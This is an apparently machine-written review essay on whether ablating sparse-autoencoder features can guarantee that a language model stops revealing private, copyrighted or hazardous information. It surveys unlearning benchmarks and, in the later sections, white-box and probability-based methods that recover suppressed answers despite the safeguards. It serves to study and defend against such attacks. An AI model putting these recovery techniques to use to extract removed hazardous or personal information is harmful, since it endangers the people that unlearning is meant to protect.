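# Can Ablating Internal Features Guarantee That a Model No Longer Reveals Protected Information?

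## Feature ablation, protected information and what a guarantee would be

Feature ablation changes what a language model does by switching off part of its internal computation while it runs. Researchers find a pattern inside the model that tends to appear when the text concerns some topic, such as a particular person or the handling of pathogens, and hold that pattern at zero. The technique comes from interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It appeals to developers whose models have learned things they should not reveal, because it costs almost nothing, while retraining a large model without the offending data is expensive. Developers can easily test whether the model still answers ordinary questions on the topic. A guarantee that nobody can extract the information by any method is a much stronger claim, and it depends on what remains in the model after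 the ablation.

### How a transformer passes information along

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. Almost all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that update these vectors one after another. The vector for a token at a given layer is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the update that each layer performs. Leaving out a rescaling step, it comes to

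h_mid = h_old + attention(h_old)

h_new = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Attention and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) each add to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP works on each token separately, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there.

The residual stream is a sum, so what an early layer writes stays in it unless a later layer writes the opposite. Information also spreads between tokens, because an attention head reads the current token and all earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). A fact that the model retrieves at a person's name can therefore turn up at any later token. Ablating a feature only at the name would leave those copies in place, which is one reason to ablate at every token.

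The same paper notes that the stream is the only channel through which components communicate. This favours ablation, because an intervention there can affect everything that later layers receive from earlier ones. But later layers also have their own weights, which ablation does not change, and an MLP in one of those layers may store the fact that the developer wants to hide.

### Splitting an activation into features

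Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the coordinates of an activation. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Some features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, others to the physicist Richard Feynman or to biological weapons.

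In symbols, the autoencoder splits an activation h like this:

h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, z₁, z₂ and so on are their strengths for this token, and b is a constant vector. The reconstruction error, e, is the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The autoencoder computes each strength by multiplying h by a learned set of weights, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared length of e plus a penalty on the strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero but makes the reconstruction less accurate, so e is rarely zero.

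To intervene, a developer picks a set of features S and replaces each strength zᵢ in that set with a chosen value cᵢ. Setting cᵢ to zero is ablation; fixing it at any chosen value, often a negative one, is clamping. The developer then rebuilds the activation and adds the error back. The result simplifies to

h′ = h − Σ (zᵢ − cᵢ)dᵢ, with the sum running over the features in S.

The error e, which is whatever the autoencoder did not reconstruct, has dropped out of the formula because the operation doesn't change it. It passes to the next layer unchanged. Templeton and colleagues intervened this way at every token, and *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) describes keeping the error as standard practice.

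In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) tried to make models forget individual authors. They found that replacing h with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error, hurt performance on material the models were supposed to keep, even before they removed any features. The error therefore contains information the model needs, and it may also contain the information the developer wants to remove.

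For example, an activation h = (3, 2, 1) might be encoded by a dictionary of two features with no constant. Feature 1 points along the first axis with strength 3, and feature 2 points along the second with strength 2. Neither feature points along the third axis, so e = (0, 0, 1). Ablating feature 1 gives (0, 2, 1), and clamping it to −4 gives (−4, 2, 1), so e is unchanged in both cases.

Suppose that feature 1 signals that a patient has diabetes. If the model signals this nowhere else, ablating feature 1 works, because later layers can no longer recover the diagnosis. But if the third coordinate is 1 for diabetic patients and 0 for everybody else, a later layer can read the diagnosis from there. The diagnosis is also still available if feature 2, which a researcher has correctly labelled "takes insulin", has strength 2 for this patient.

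Real dictionaries typically have more directions than the activation has coordinates, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. If feature 2 pointed along (0.6, 0.8, 0) with the same strength of 2, ablating feature 1 would leave 1.2 in the first coordinate.

### How much the features miss

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error. Later ones often score above 99%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows why such scores can mislead. In many models, a few enormous values put most of the variance in a single direction, which the autoencoder reproduces almost perfectly. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Across the models tested, the missing share ranged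 from 12% to 33%. Figures like these need careful reading because researchers have used the name "dark matter" for several different quantities, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

None of these quantities measures protected information. A yes-or-no fact about one person can sit in a component that adds almost nothing to the variance. In a Qwen model, Zehavi and colleagues took the three strongest directions in the background activations, removed them from the activations for the authors to be forgotten, and found the three strongest directions in what was left. The background directions carried about 329 times as much energy (squared size) as the remaining ones. Training that rewards accurate reconstruction will therefore favour the background over the one person the developer cares about.

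Rare subjects may have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They estimate that a dictionary needs around a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, and most private individuals are surely mentioned less often than that. Information can still be present without a dedicated feature. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

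A sensible label also does not show that a feature is the only place where the model represents the protected information. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), fifteen features that researchers had labelled as carrying names accounted for 30.7% of the variance in the activation under study, while the whole dictionary accounted for 99.7%. The rest may or may not concern names. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

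Cui and colleagues call a set of features a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour, and a complete bottleneck if, with the features clamped, no permitted change to the rest of the activation can restore the behaviour. A guarantee requires a complete bottleneck, but most of the evidence that ties features to concepts establishes only a causal handle.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

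Protected information is whatever the model must not reveal, and it comes in at least three kinds that behave quite differently.

One person's record is the narrowest kind of protected information. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and that data is a fairly definite list of names, dates and facts. But the model has also learned a great deal about similar people. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user who enters public details about someone, such as an address, and gets back that person's health status, which the model has inferred from what it learned about others.

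US copyright protects expression but not facts or ideas, so preventing a model from reproducing long verbatim passages provides much of the protection a copyrighted text needs. However, Bogen and colleagues note that no program can decide when two works are "substantially similar" in the legal sense. Confidential texts are harder to protect because a good paraphrase of a trade secret is as damaging as a quotation.

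Dangerous knowledge has no clear boundary. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. Where to draw the line is a policy decision. Even once it is made, there may be no set of documents whose removal would be enough, because a capable model can work out a missing step from ordinary textbooks.

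Attackers also differ in what they can do to a model. The weakest can only ask it questions, but may use trick prompts and automated searches for strings of text that unlock an answer. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and activations and change how it runs. The strongest can also retrain the model, and may use a little further training to bring back removed knowledge, which researchers call relearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers slightly differently. Its middle category is a "gray-box" attacker who knows the model's architecture or the removal method, and who may already do some relearning. It seems better to treat retraining as a separate ability, because an attacker may be able to retrain a model without being able to look inside it. Some companies will fine-tune a model for customers while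 keeping its weights secret.

Shankar and colleagues also recommend different defences for different kinds of protected information. They argue that stopping the output is enough for copyrighted text, that personal data requires weakening the model's internal representation, and that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it depends on assumptions about access. Once a developer publishes the weights, someone looking for a copyrighted novel has white-box access too.

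Whether ablation can protect information depends most on the attacker's access to the model. The clamp is an extra step in the program that runs the model, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) acknowledge in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* that their method changes only the output and leaves the knowledge in the weights. They add that it may still help where users reach the model only through an API, a service that takes in prompts and returns text. Run-time ablation therefore cannot guarantee protection against an attacker who is free to delete it. Whether a guarantee is possible remains open for models that stay on the developer's servers and for methods that write the change into the weights.

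### Suppression, deletion and guarantees

A developer has suppressed information when the model stops stating it, even though the model may still hold it. Deletion is stronger because it requires that nobody can obtain the information from the model by any method in a stated class. Ablation at run time is suppression by construction, so anyone who claims that it does more than suppress information has to argue for that separately. The survey *SoK* (2025) draws a similar distinction between methods that aim to remove knowledge and methods that aim only to keep it out of the output, and acknowledges that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

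"Unlearning" in the broad sense covers both, since it means any method that tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for a stricter standard. Under that standard, the developer specifies the data whose influence should be removed (the forget set), and the resulting model must be indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch without that data. They class run-time interventions as external filters.

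The stricter standard still differs from deletion, and a model can meet either one without meeting the other. A model that refuses every question about a person may reveal nothing to a questioner but behave quite unlike the retrained model. The model in the health example could have been retrained without any record of the person, which would fully meet the retraining standard, and still reveal the person's health.

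A guarantee is a stated bound that holds for every attacker in a named class. For example, the developer could commit to a small number ε and guarantee that, for every attacker in the class, the chance of obtaining the secret with the model's help exceeds the chance of guessing it without the model by at most ε. The bound is measured against guessing because anyone can get a yes-or-no diagnosis right half the time by tossing a coin. The class may be modest, such as everyone who sends at most a thousand questions. The model also has to remain useful, since otherwise a program that always prints the same sentence would meet the bound.

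Passing a list of tests shows only that those particular attempts failed. If a developer draws 3,000 prompts at random and the model leaks nothing, the leak rate for prompts drawn the same way is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But an attacker chooses prompts deliberately and needs only one that works. Shankar and colleagues write that a method's security guarantee is only as strong as the class of attacker it has faced in testing. Even that overstates what testing shows, because a guarantee has to cover every attacker in the class, including those nobody thought of, and tests sample only a few.

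People who publish data about individuals faced a similar problem long before language models. They remove names and other identifying details, release the rest, and have to hope that nobody can infer what was removed by combining the remaining data with other sources. Ablation also removes a chosen list of features and leaves the rest, so the history of de-identified data is evidence about how far we can trust this kind of removal.

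## Experiments on whether ablation stops a model from answering

A publisher can check that names have been deleted from a file by reading it. The nearest equivalent for an ablated model is to ask it questions and see whether it still answers. Feature ablation did poorly on this test in 2024 but has improved a great deal since.

Farrell and colleagues also see a reason to prefer ablation to other methods that score equally well. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small amount of specially chosen data. They object that nobody can see what fine-tuning changes inside the model. They hope that switching off features with a known meaning would give people more confidence that the knowledge has been removed and isn't just missing from the answers.

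### Zeroing a feature and clamping it below zero

Many of the experiments use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Farrell and colleagues tested two small Google models on the 1,273 biology questions, known as WMDP-Bio. The older model, gemma-2b-it, answered 44% of them correctly, while guessing would give about 25%.

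Forgetting can be tested only on what the model knew before ablation. To help exclude lucky guesses, the experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. That left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it and 522 for its successor, gemma-2-2b-it. The filter also excludes anything the model partly knows, which an attacker might still find useful.

To choose features, they ran the model over two collections of text, one from the hazardous field and one from Wikipedia, and counted how often each feature was active in each. They discarded features active on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens, then took the remaining features that were most often active on the hazardous text, usually 10, 20 or 50.

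One case study changed a single feature, which responded to text about evolution and adaptation. On one WMDP-Bio question, the feature was active mainly on the correct option. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the correct option a probability above 99%. Clamping it at −5 changed very little. As the clamp went from −10 to −20, the probability moved to one of the wrong options, which ended up above 99%. Accuracy on unrelated questions held steady down to a clamp of −30.

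The clamp that worked was far outside the feature's normal range. The feature reached at most 10.88 on 176,000 tokens of WMDP-Bio text, so setting it to zero subtracts at most about 11 units of its direction from the activation. A clamp at −20 subtracts up to 31 units, at least 20 of which the feature had not contributed. It is hard to call this removal, because the intervention adds a large vector pointing away from the topic, and the later layers then produce another answer.

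Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction of that vector matters. They kept the same features as triggers, but whenever one became active, they clamped a random feature instead. This worked much less well in gemma-2-2b-it, but about equally well in gemma-2b-it. The second result suggests that in the older model the biology features only detected the topic, and that any large enough change to the activations would have disrupted the answer.

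Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Knowledge Microscope* that setting one strongly active feature to zero cut the probability of the correct answer to a factual question by about 60% in two Gemma 2 models. But they picked the features most active on that fact. They also passed the autoencoder's reconstruction to the rest of the model without adding the error back, which may account for some of the drop.

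The yardstick for most of this work is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that came out together with WMDP in 2024. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, write its training loss as

loss = ‖h_forget − r‖² + α‖h_retain − h_original‖²

The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random vector r. The second keeps the activations for harmless text close to those of the original model, and α sets the balance between them. In the 2024 comparison on gemma-2-2b-it, clamping 10 to 20 features could match RMU's score on the hazardous questions. Clamping did more damage than RMU to performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the intervention would have to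 get much better.

### Clamping only when the topic comes up

Part of the damage comes from clamping every token where a chosen feature is active, including a stray mention of adaptation in a history question. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, first raised the activation level that triggers the clamp. Their more aggressive version monitors ten biology features and, when any of them exceeds a threshold, sets a separate feature labeled "refusal" to −500. This lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 58.6% to 27.2%, below RMU's 31.5%, but it also reduced general knowledge somewhat, which RMU did not.

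This version leaves every biology feature unchanged and uses their activation to trigger a disturbance elsewhere. The developers also searched automatically for a 32-token string that would restore an answer, but the model kept producing gibberish. They consider this only weak evidence that the method is robust, since the same search failed against RMU, and other researchers had already broken established unlearning methods with more computing power.

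Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, used a more careful test for when to intervene. Their "dynamic guardrails" measure the share of tokens in a prompt on which at least one selected feature is active. If the share is above a threshold, they clamp all the selected features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise they leave the model unchanged. The threshold is set so that 95% of ordinary Wikipedia passages fall below it.

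Muhamed and colleagues compared methods on the 522 questions that gemma-2-2b-it gets right in every order of the answer options. They tuned each method to lower the model's score on these questions as far as possible while keeping 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects. The 2024 clamping method left 59.2% of the answers correct, RMU left 50.0%, and the guardrails left 29.6%. The guardrails also kept working through four successive removal requests, while fine-tuning methods degraded with each one. They still beat RMU when their features were chosen without hazardous text, by searching a public catalogue of feature labels for "Biology". This is probably the best evidence that features are useful for targeting a topic.

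The guardrails were less effective at stopping the model from reproducing exact wording, which is mostly what a copyright holder cares about. On MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, the score for answering questions about the content fell by 98.5% for news and 94.7% for books, but the score for reproducing the text word for word fell by only about 44% for both.

Adding unrelated text to a question can also bring it below a threshold on the share of flagged tokens. If 20 tokens of a 50-token question are flagged, the share is 40%, but it falls to about 2% when the same question is placed inside 1,000 tokens of unrelated text. Muhamed and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee complete removal.

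### Writing the change into the weights

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without a clamp, so some developers use features to guide a permanent change to the weights. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model until the hazardous features stay inactive with no clamp applied. One term of the training loss penalises the strength of those features on hazardous text. A second term keeps the activations on harmless biology close to the original model's, and a third does the same for a few fluent sentences on the topic.

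Harmless biology is hard to preserve because it is so closely related to the knowledge being removed. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on school and college biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1% under CRISP, and to 67.8% under RMU. Judges' ratings of fluency on prompts about the topic fell from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2 under CRISP, and were even lower under RMU.

Ashuach and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and say that information may survive in distributed form. Their loss measures only the features, so a model could achieve a low loss while keeping the same knowledge in the reconstruction error. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) says that manipulating features cannot affect this error.

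Wang and colleagues keep RMU's loss but add the directions of the features most and least active on the hazardous text. Training pushes hazardous activations towards a random vector within the least active set, and a penalty confines the weight changes to the space that the most active set spans. For comparison, they also steered the model with a single cybersecurity feature at run time. This reduced accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 29.9%, but it was not selective: general knowledge fell from 56.8% to 35.8%, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 43.8% to zero.

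The table gives each team's best reported result, in percent. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, and the first two teams used only parts of it.

| Source | Model | Hazardous questions | Before | After | RMU | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues | gemma-2-2b | biology, all | 58.6 | 27.2 | 31.5 | 57.1, 53.5 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | gemma-2-2b-it | biology, 522 filtered | 100 | 29.6 | 50.0 | 100, 99.3 |
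| Ashuach and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | biology, test half | 68.3 | 30.9 | 34.5 | 61.2, 60.3 |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | biology, test half | 55.3 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 46.3, 46.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | gemma-2-2b-it | cybersecurity | 37.6 | 23.9 | 27.1 | 56.8, 55.6 |

The rows cannot be used to rank the methods. RMU's score varies because each team tuned it under different constraints, and developers have an incentive to tune their own method well. Still, four teams lowered small models' accuracy on hazardous questions to close to 25%, and three of them did so with little loss of the models' general knowledge.

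### Removing one person

Personal data is a harder target, because few private individuals are likely to have a feature of their own. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as identity numbers, with six phrasings of the question for each. Their method, FeatureErase, finds the MLP weights that correspond most closely to a fact's features and sets them to zero. The models still gave the private fact about 20% of the time, and about 30% of the time when the question used different words. Editing individual neurons was less effective, with rates of about 35% and 75%. After FeatureErase, the models also got about 30% of unrelated questions wrong.

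Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, argue that "muting a response is not the same as forgetting it". They look for features that separate names the model knows from names it has not seen, then fine-tune the model so that the person's name activates the "unknown" features. This specifies the state the model should reach when it forgets, which most methods do not do. However, the training uses only the last token of the name, so a question that identifies the person by job and home town may not trigger the change.

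Zehavi and colleagues blame the way researchers train the autoencoders. Suppose an activation is a sum of parts, one for each concept, and call the average squared length of part j its energy, E_j. Let C_j be the fraction of that energy that the autoencoder captures. If the parts are uncorrelated, and the errors in reproducing them are too, the reconstruction loss is

loss = Σ E_j (1 − C_j)

Improving C_j by a small amount therefore reduces the loss by that amount times E_j. With the measured 329-fold energy gap, capturing another 0.3% of the background reduces the loss as much as completely capturing the authors to be forgotten. The calculation describes an incentive in training but does not prove that a feature for one person can never appear.

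Their remedy, SCALPEL, adds a contrastive term to the training that rewards the autoencoder for distinguishing the target from everything else. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. A model learns about these authors through fine-tuning and must then forget a random subset of them, so the material to forget and the material to keep share the same style and format.

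For each author to be forgotten, the researchers wrote the same facts in many forms, including biographies, paraphrases and multi-step questions, and translated them into other languages and back, keeping names and dates fixed. The contrastive term rewards similar feature strengths for texts about the same author and different ones for texts about anything else. Partly shared features cause problems here, so the dictionary has one block for features common to all the texts and another for features specific to the targets. Only features in the second block may be ablated.

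A feature is selective here if its average strength is much higher on the target author than on background text. For the five best features per author, the average ratio of the two strengths was about 1.9 with an ordinary autoencoder, 4.0 with a simple contrastive one and 24.5 with SCALPEL's two blocks. Because an ordinary autoencoder's best features are still about half as strong on background text, ablating them also damages the model's handling of that text.

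Greater selectivity did not always produce more forgetting. While tuning each method, Zehavi and colleagues measured how much more probability the model gave to correct answers about authors outside the forget set than to correct answers about those in it. On a Qwen model, the best gap was 0.07 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.53 for both contrastive versions and RMU. The contrastive term therefore widened the gap substantially, but the further sixfold gain in selectivity barely changed it.

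SCALPEL also has a mathematical bound on the average disturbance to background activations. If every ablated feature is at least s times stronger on the target than on the background, this disturbance is at most the features' total average strength on the target, times the strength of the intervention, divided by s. The bound limits the average effect on people the model should remember, but not how much remains about the person it should forget. The intervention can also push a feature's contribution well past zero, since the search covered strengths of up to 32 times that contribution. The developers say that the trace stays in the weights and that their results are "not certified deletion".

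### Producing French and understanding it

The clearest evidence on how ablation affects a model's knowledge comes from an experiment that didn't involve protected information. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that when researchers ablated a single French feature in Google's Gemma 3, the model stopped producing French but still understood it, and its general reasoning was intact. The researchers conclude that such interventions bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

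Earlier evidence was mixed on whether language-specific features select the output language or store knowledge of it. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one feature at one layer can switch the output language with up to 90% success, which suggests that the feature acts more as a selector. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that ablating two features specific to a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language, with far less effect on others, and interpreted this as a lost capability. But predicting the next French word depends on both how likely the model is to write in French and how well it knows French, so that measurement cannot separate the two.

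The French result shows that ablation can stop a model from expressing knowledge without removing that knowledge. If the same is true of private facts, a model that no longer states a patient's diagnosis could still use it when asked to suggest a suitable diet. But private facts may differ, because a multilingual model constantly has to choose an output language and so plausibly has a separate mechanism for doing so. There is no obvious reason for it to have such a mechanism for one person's diagnosis. Other experiments would have to measure how often a model can still use facts that ablation has stopped it from stating.

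### What a score near 25% shows

If the questions in a question-and-answer test resemble what ordinary users ask, a low score means that those users will mostly not get the information. A correct answer proves that the information is still available, provided guessing can be ruled out. But a low score is not good evidence that the information is absent from the model.

An average score can hide individual leaks, which matters when the information is dangerous or personal. A score of 29.6% on 522 questions is about 155 correct answers, compared with about 130 from guessing. The model might be guessing at nearly everything with a little residual knowledge, or it might know about 32 answers perfectly and guess the other 490.

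The order of the answer options also affects the results. In the 2024 experiments, the clamp made the model answer incorrectly in as few as 2 or as many as all 24 of the possible orders, depending on the feature and the question. A test that used only one of those 2 orders would have recorded forgetting even though the model still answered correctly in the other 22. After RMU, one of the Gemma models chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, so part of its low score may reflect a bias toward that letter.

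A model may also score badly because it is broken. Seo and Kim (2026) tested for this in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, using LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that writes by repeatedly filling in blanks across a whole passage. They fine-tuned it to suppress 64 feature directions at each of three layers, and its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43.0% to 26.8%. When they instead suppressed features drawn at random from the same dictionary, accuracy fell to 30.2%, so almost four-fifths of the drop did not depend on choosing the right features.

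They then had the suppressed model write its own answers to 100 cybersecurity prompts, and 91 were empty. They conclude that lower multiple-choice accuracy alone does not prove that the information was removed. Models that write one token after another may break less easily, but the check takes little compute and every developer could run it.

The remaining problem is that rewording the questions can raise a steered model's score. Wang and colleagues rewrote the cybersecurity questions in four ways, such as posing them as a hypothetical scenario or as part of a short story. The model under single-feature steering scored between 33% and 42% on the rewritten questions, up from 29.9% on the originals. The unmodified model had scored 37.6% on the originals. Wang and colleagues' own method stayed at or below 25%, but they tested it only against these four fixed patterns of rewriting.

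## Experiments that recover removed information without retraining

Rewording a question tests only the text a model writes. Researchers with white-box access can test more directly whether the activations still carry an answer that the model no longer gives. In the experiments below, they do not change the weights after the removal, so the model cannot relearn the information.

### Recovery while the clamp stays on

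Switching off a run-time clamp brings the knowledge back. Cui and colleagues instead kept the clamp on and looked for a small change to the clamped activation that would restore the suppressed behaviour without changing the clamped features' values. They call this post-intervention recovery.

They counted only "valid flips", cases where the original model shows the behaviour and the clamped model does not. This rule excludes questions that the original model never answered correctly and questions that the clamped model still answers correctly, because there is nothing to recover in either case.

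If h′ is the activation after the clamp, the search adds a vector δ to it:

h″ = h′ + δ

The search uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each coordinate would affect the output. It may not change the weights, lift the clamp or pick other features, and δ must stay below a size limit. A further condition stops δ from simply undoing the clamp. For every clamped feature i,

aᵢ · δ = 0

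where aᵢ is the list of weights by which the autoencoder multiplies an activation to get that feature's strength. When this product is zero, the autoencoder computes the same strength with δ as without it. The researchers also measured afterwards how far the clamped features had moved.

One of their tests used Targeted Probe Perturbation, a benchmark built on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Here the property was the class of a biography or product review. Ablating the features that the benchmark selects for a class made the probe miss texts it had previously recognised. The search restored the probe's original classification in 81.9% of valid flips when δ could point in any direction, and in 74.9% with the condition in force. The condition also reduced the average reactivation of the ablated features from 0.013 to 0.002. The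 rate of recoveries in which every ablated feature stayed essentially off rose from 10.3% to 68.0%.

The other knowledge test clamped biology features and used WMDP-Bio questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. Here a valid flip is one question in one order, and there were 91. The unrestricted search restored the correct answer in all 91 but moved the clamped features a good deal, while the restricted search restored it in 90 without measurably moving them.

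Cui and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 94.0% to 99.8% for that last result. The interval treats the flips as independent, which they may not be. One question can contribute up to 24 flips, so 91 flips could come from as few as four questions.

The researchers also varied the size limit on six of the flips. The restricted search recovered no answers at a limit of 2, four at 5 and all six at 10, so a moderate limit was enough. The clamped features did not change at any limit. In separate experiments on models that refuse requests, they traced the recovery mainly to the reconstruction error.

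The researchers claim only that recovery paths exist in the settings they tested, not that every possible clamp must fail. They acknowledge that some of their samples are small and that other dictionaries, or clamps across more layers, might do better. They describe the method as a white-box diagnostic rather than a directly usable attack, since it needs the model's activations and gradients.

### Whether the search restored the answer or supplied it

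The WMDP-Bio search optimized δ to make the correct option more likely, so whoever ran it had to know the answer. That gave the search the two bits of information needed to pick one option out of four. Cui and colleagues report no run aimed at a wrong option, so their result could mean either that the clamped activation still carried the answer or that δ supplied it.

The earlier health example shows how forcing would work. Ablating the diabetes feature left the activation (0, 2, 1), where the 1 in the third coordinate still revealed the diagnosis. For a patient without diabetes, the third coordinate would be 0. A search for a δ that produces "diabetic" could set δ = (0, 0, 1), which satisfies the condition because the ablated feature reads only the first coordinate. A later layer would then indicate diabetes in a patient who doesn't have it, so the search would have succeeded without recovering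 any information.

The probe experiment has the same weakness. Its search raised the probe's own score, and every valid flip was a text that the probe had assigned to the class before the ablation. A δ that made the probe assign every text to the class would therefore have scored just as well.

The missing control would take little extra work. Researchers could run the same search on the same flips, with the same size limit, but aim it at each of the three wrong options. If the search reached the wrong options about as often as the correct one, we could learn nothing about stored knowledge from the 90 recoveries. If the correct option consistently needed a smaller push, that would be good evidence that the clamped activation still favoured it. The test on six flips measured the size of the push only for correct answers, so it cannot show whether wrong answers would need a larger one.

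Optimised vectors can make language models output almost anything, so using them to extract a removed answer may not show that the model still held it. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied soft tokens, which are optimised vectors added to the prompt in place of ordinary words. They tested seven unlearning methods using TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. To produce a given answer, the unlearned versions of Llama 2 needed between 3.06 and 3.40 soft tokens on average. The version that had learned about the authors needed 2.95, and the original Llama 2, which had never seen them, needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single soft token could also make a model print 150 random characters, which no model could have memorised.

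*Cramming* experiments optimise a single vector to make a model reproduce a long text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that one such vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens, or nearly 800 random tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) finds that these vectors can work by steering the model in a brittle way, without encoding information that the model can use flexibly.

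These vectors enter at the input and were not subject to any constraint on clamped features, so the comparison with Cui and colleagues is imperfect. However, their search had to change only one letter. A similar search could probably reach many wrong answers too, though perhaps not with as small a perturbation.

The toy model in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) illustrates a proper test. The researchers trained small networks to compress 16 features into four dimensions and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to stop reporting one feature, B. In 100 of these networks, B shared an axis with another feature, A, and pointed the opposite way. The researchers tried two repairs and checked each on inputs with and without B.

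Restoring one constant in the output layer to its earlier value worked reasonably well. The repaired network scored an input with B above an input without B about 82% of the time, up from roughly 50%. The other repair replaced the suppressed score with its absolute value. This also raised the output for inputs with B, but it raised the output even more when only A was present, and it ranked the pairs correctly just 16% of the time. A researcher who tested only inputs with B would have mistaken this for a recovery.

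The feature-clamp experiments show that holding the chosen features fixed does not determine the model's answer, which is a narrower finding than the headline figures suggest. It is enough to reject the claim that those features are a complete bottleneck, as Cui and colleagues define it. But a model that had never learned the answer might fail the same test, because someone who knows the answer can probably make any model produce it. A useful standard for protecting information has to address whether people who don't already know the answer can get it from the model.

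### Invented profiles and a model that never saw them

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, built an audit that meets this standard. They invented 400 people by combining 20 first names with 20 surnames, and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. Four phrasings of each question produced 6,400 question-answer pairs. They trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B until the models had memorized this data, then applied five unlearning methods to part of it.

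All five methods change the weights by fine-tuning, so the study does not test feature ablation. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the answers in the forget set less likely. One variant adds normal training on a retain set, and another (GA+KL) penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on the retain set. Preference optimisation teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the unwanted answers less likely, but its effect weakens as their probability falls below the original level.

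The auditors had the questions, the opening words of the answers and the format of the missing value, but not the value itself. They examined the probabilities that the unlearned model assigned to each possible next letter or digit, and chose one by a fixed rule that did not depend on the right answer.

After GA+KL training, the auditors could still read nearly 97% of the information about the forgotten postcodes from DeepSeek-7B's output probabilities. The model answered questions about the postcodes with strings of meaningless digits, so by the usual measure it had forgotten them completely. But training had made the correct characters so improbable that the auditors could identify them by their very low probability.

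The 97% score is the share of characters that matched, not the share of postcodes recovered in full. The postcode forget set covered only five people, whose postcodes have 30 characters in total, so 97% corresponds to about one wrong character in 30. Guessing could not come close to that accuracy.

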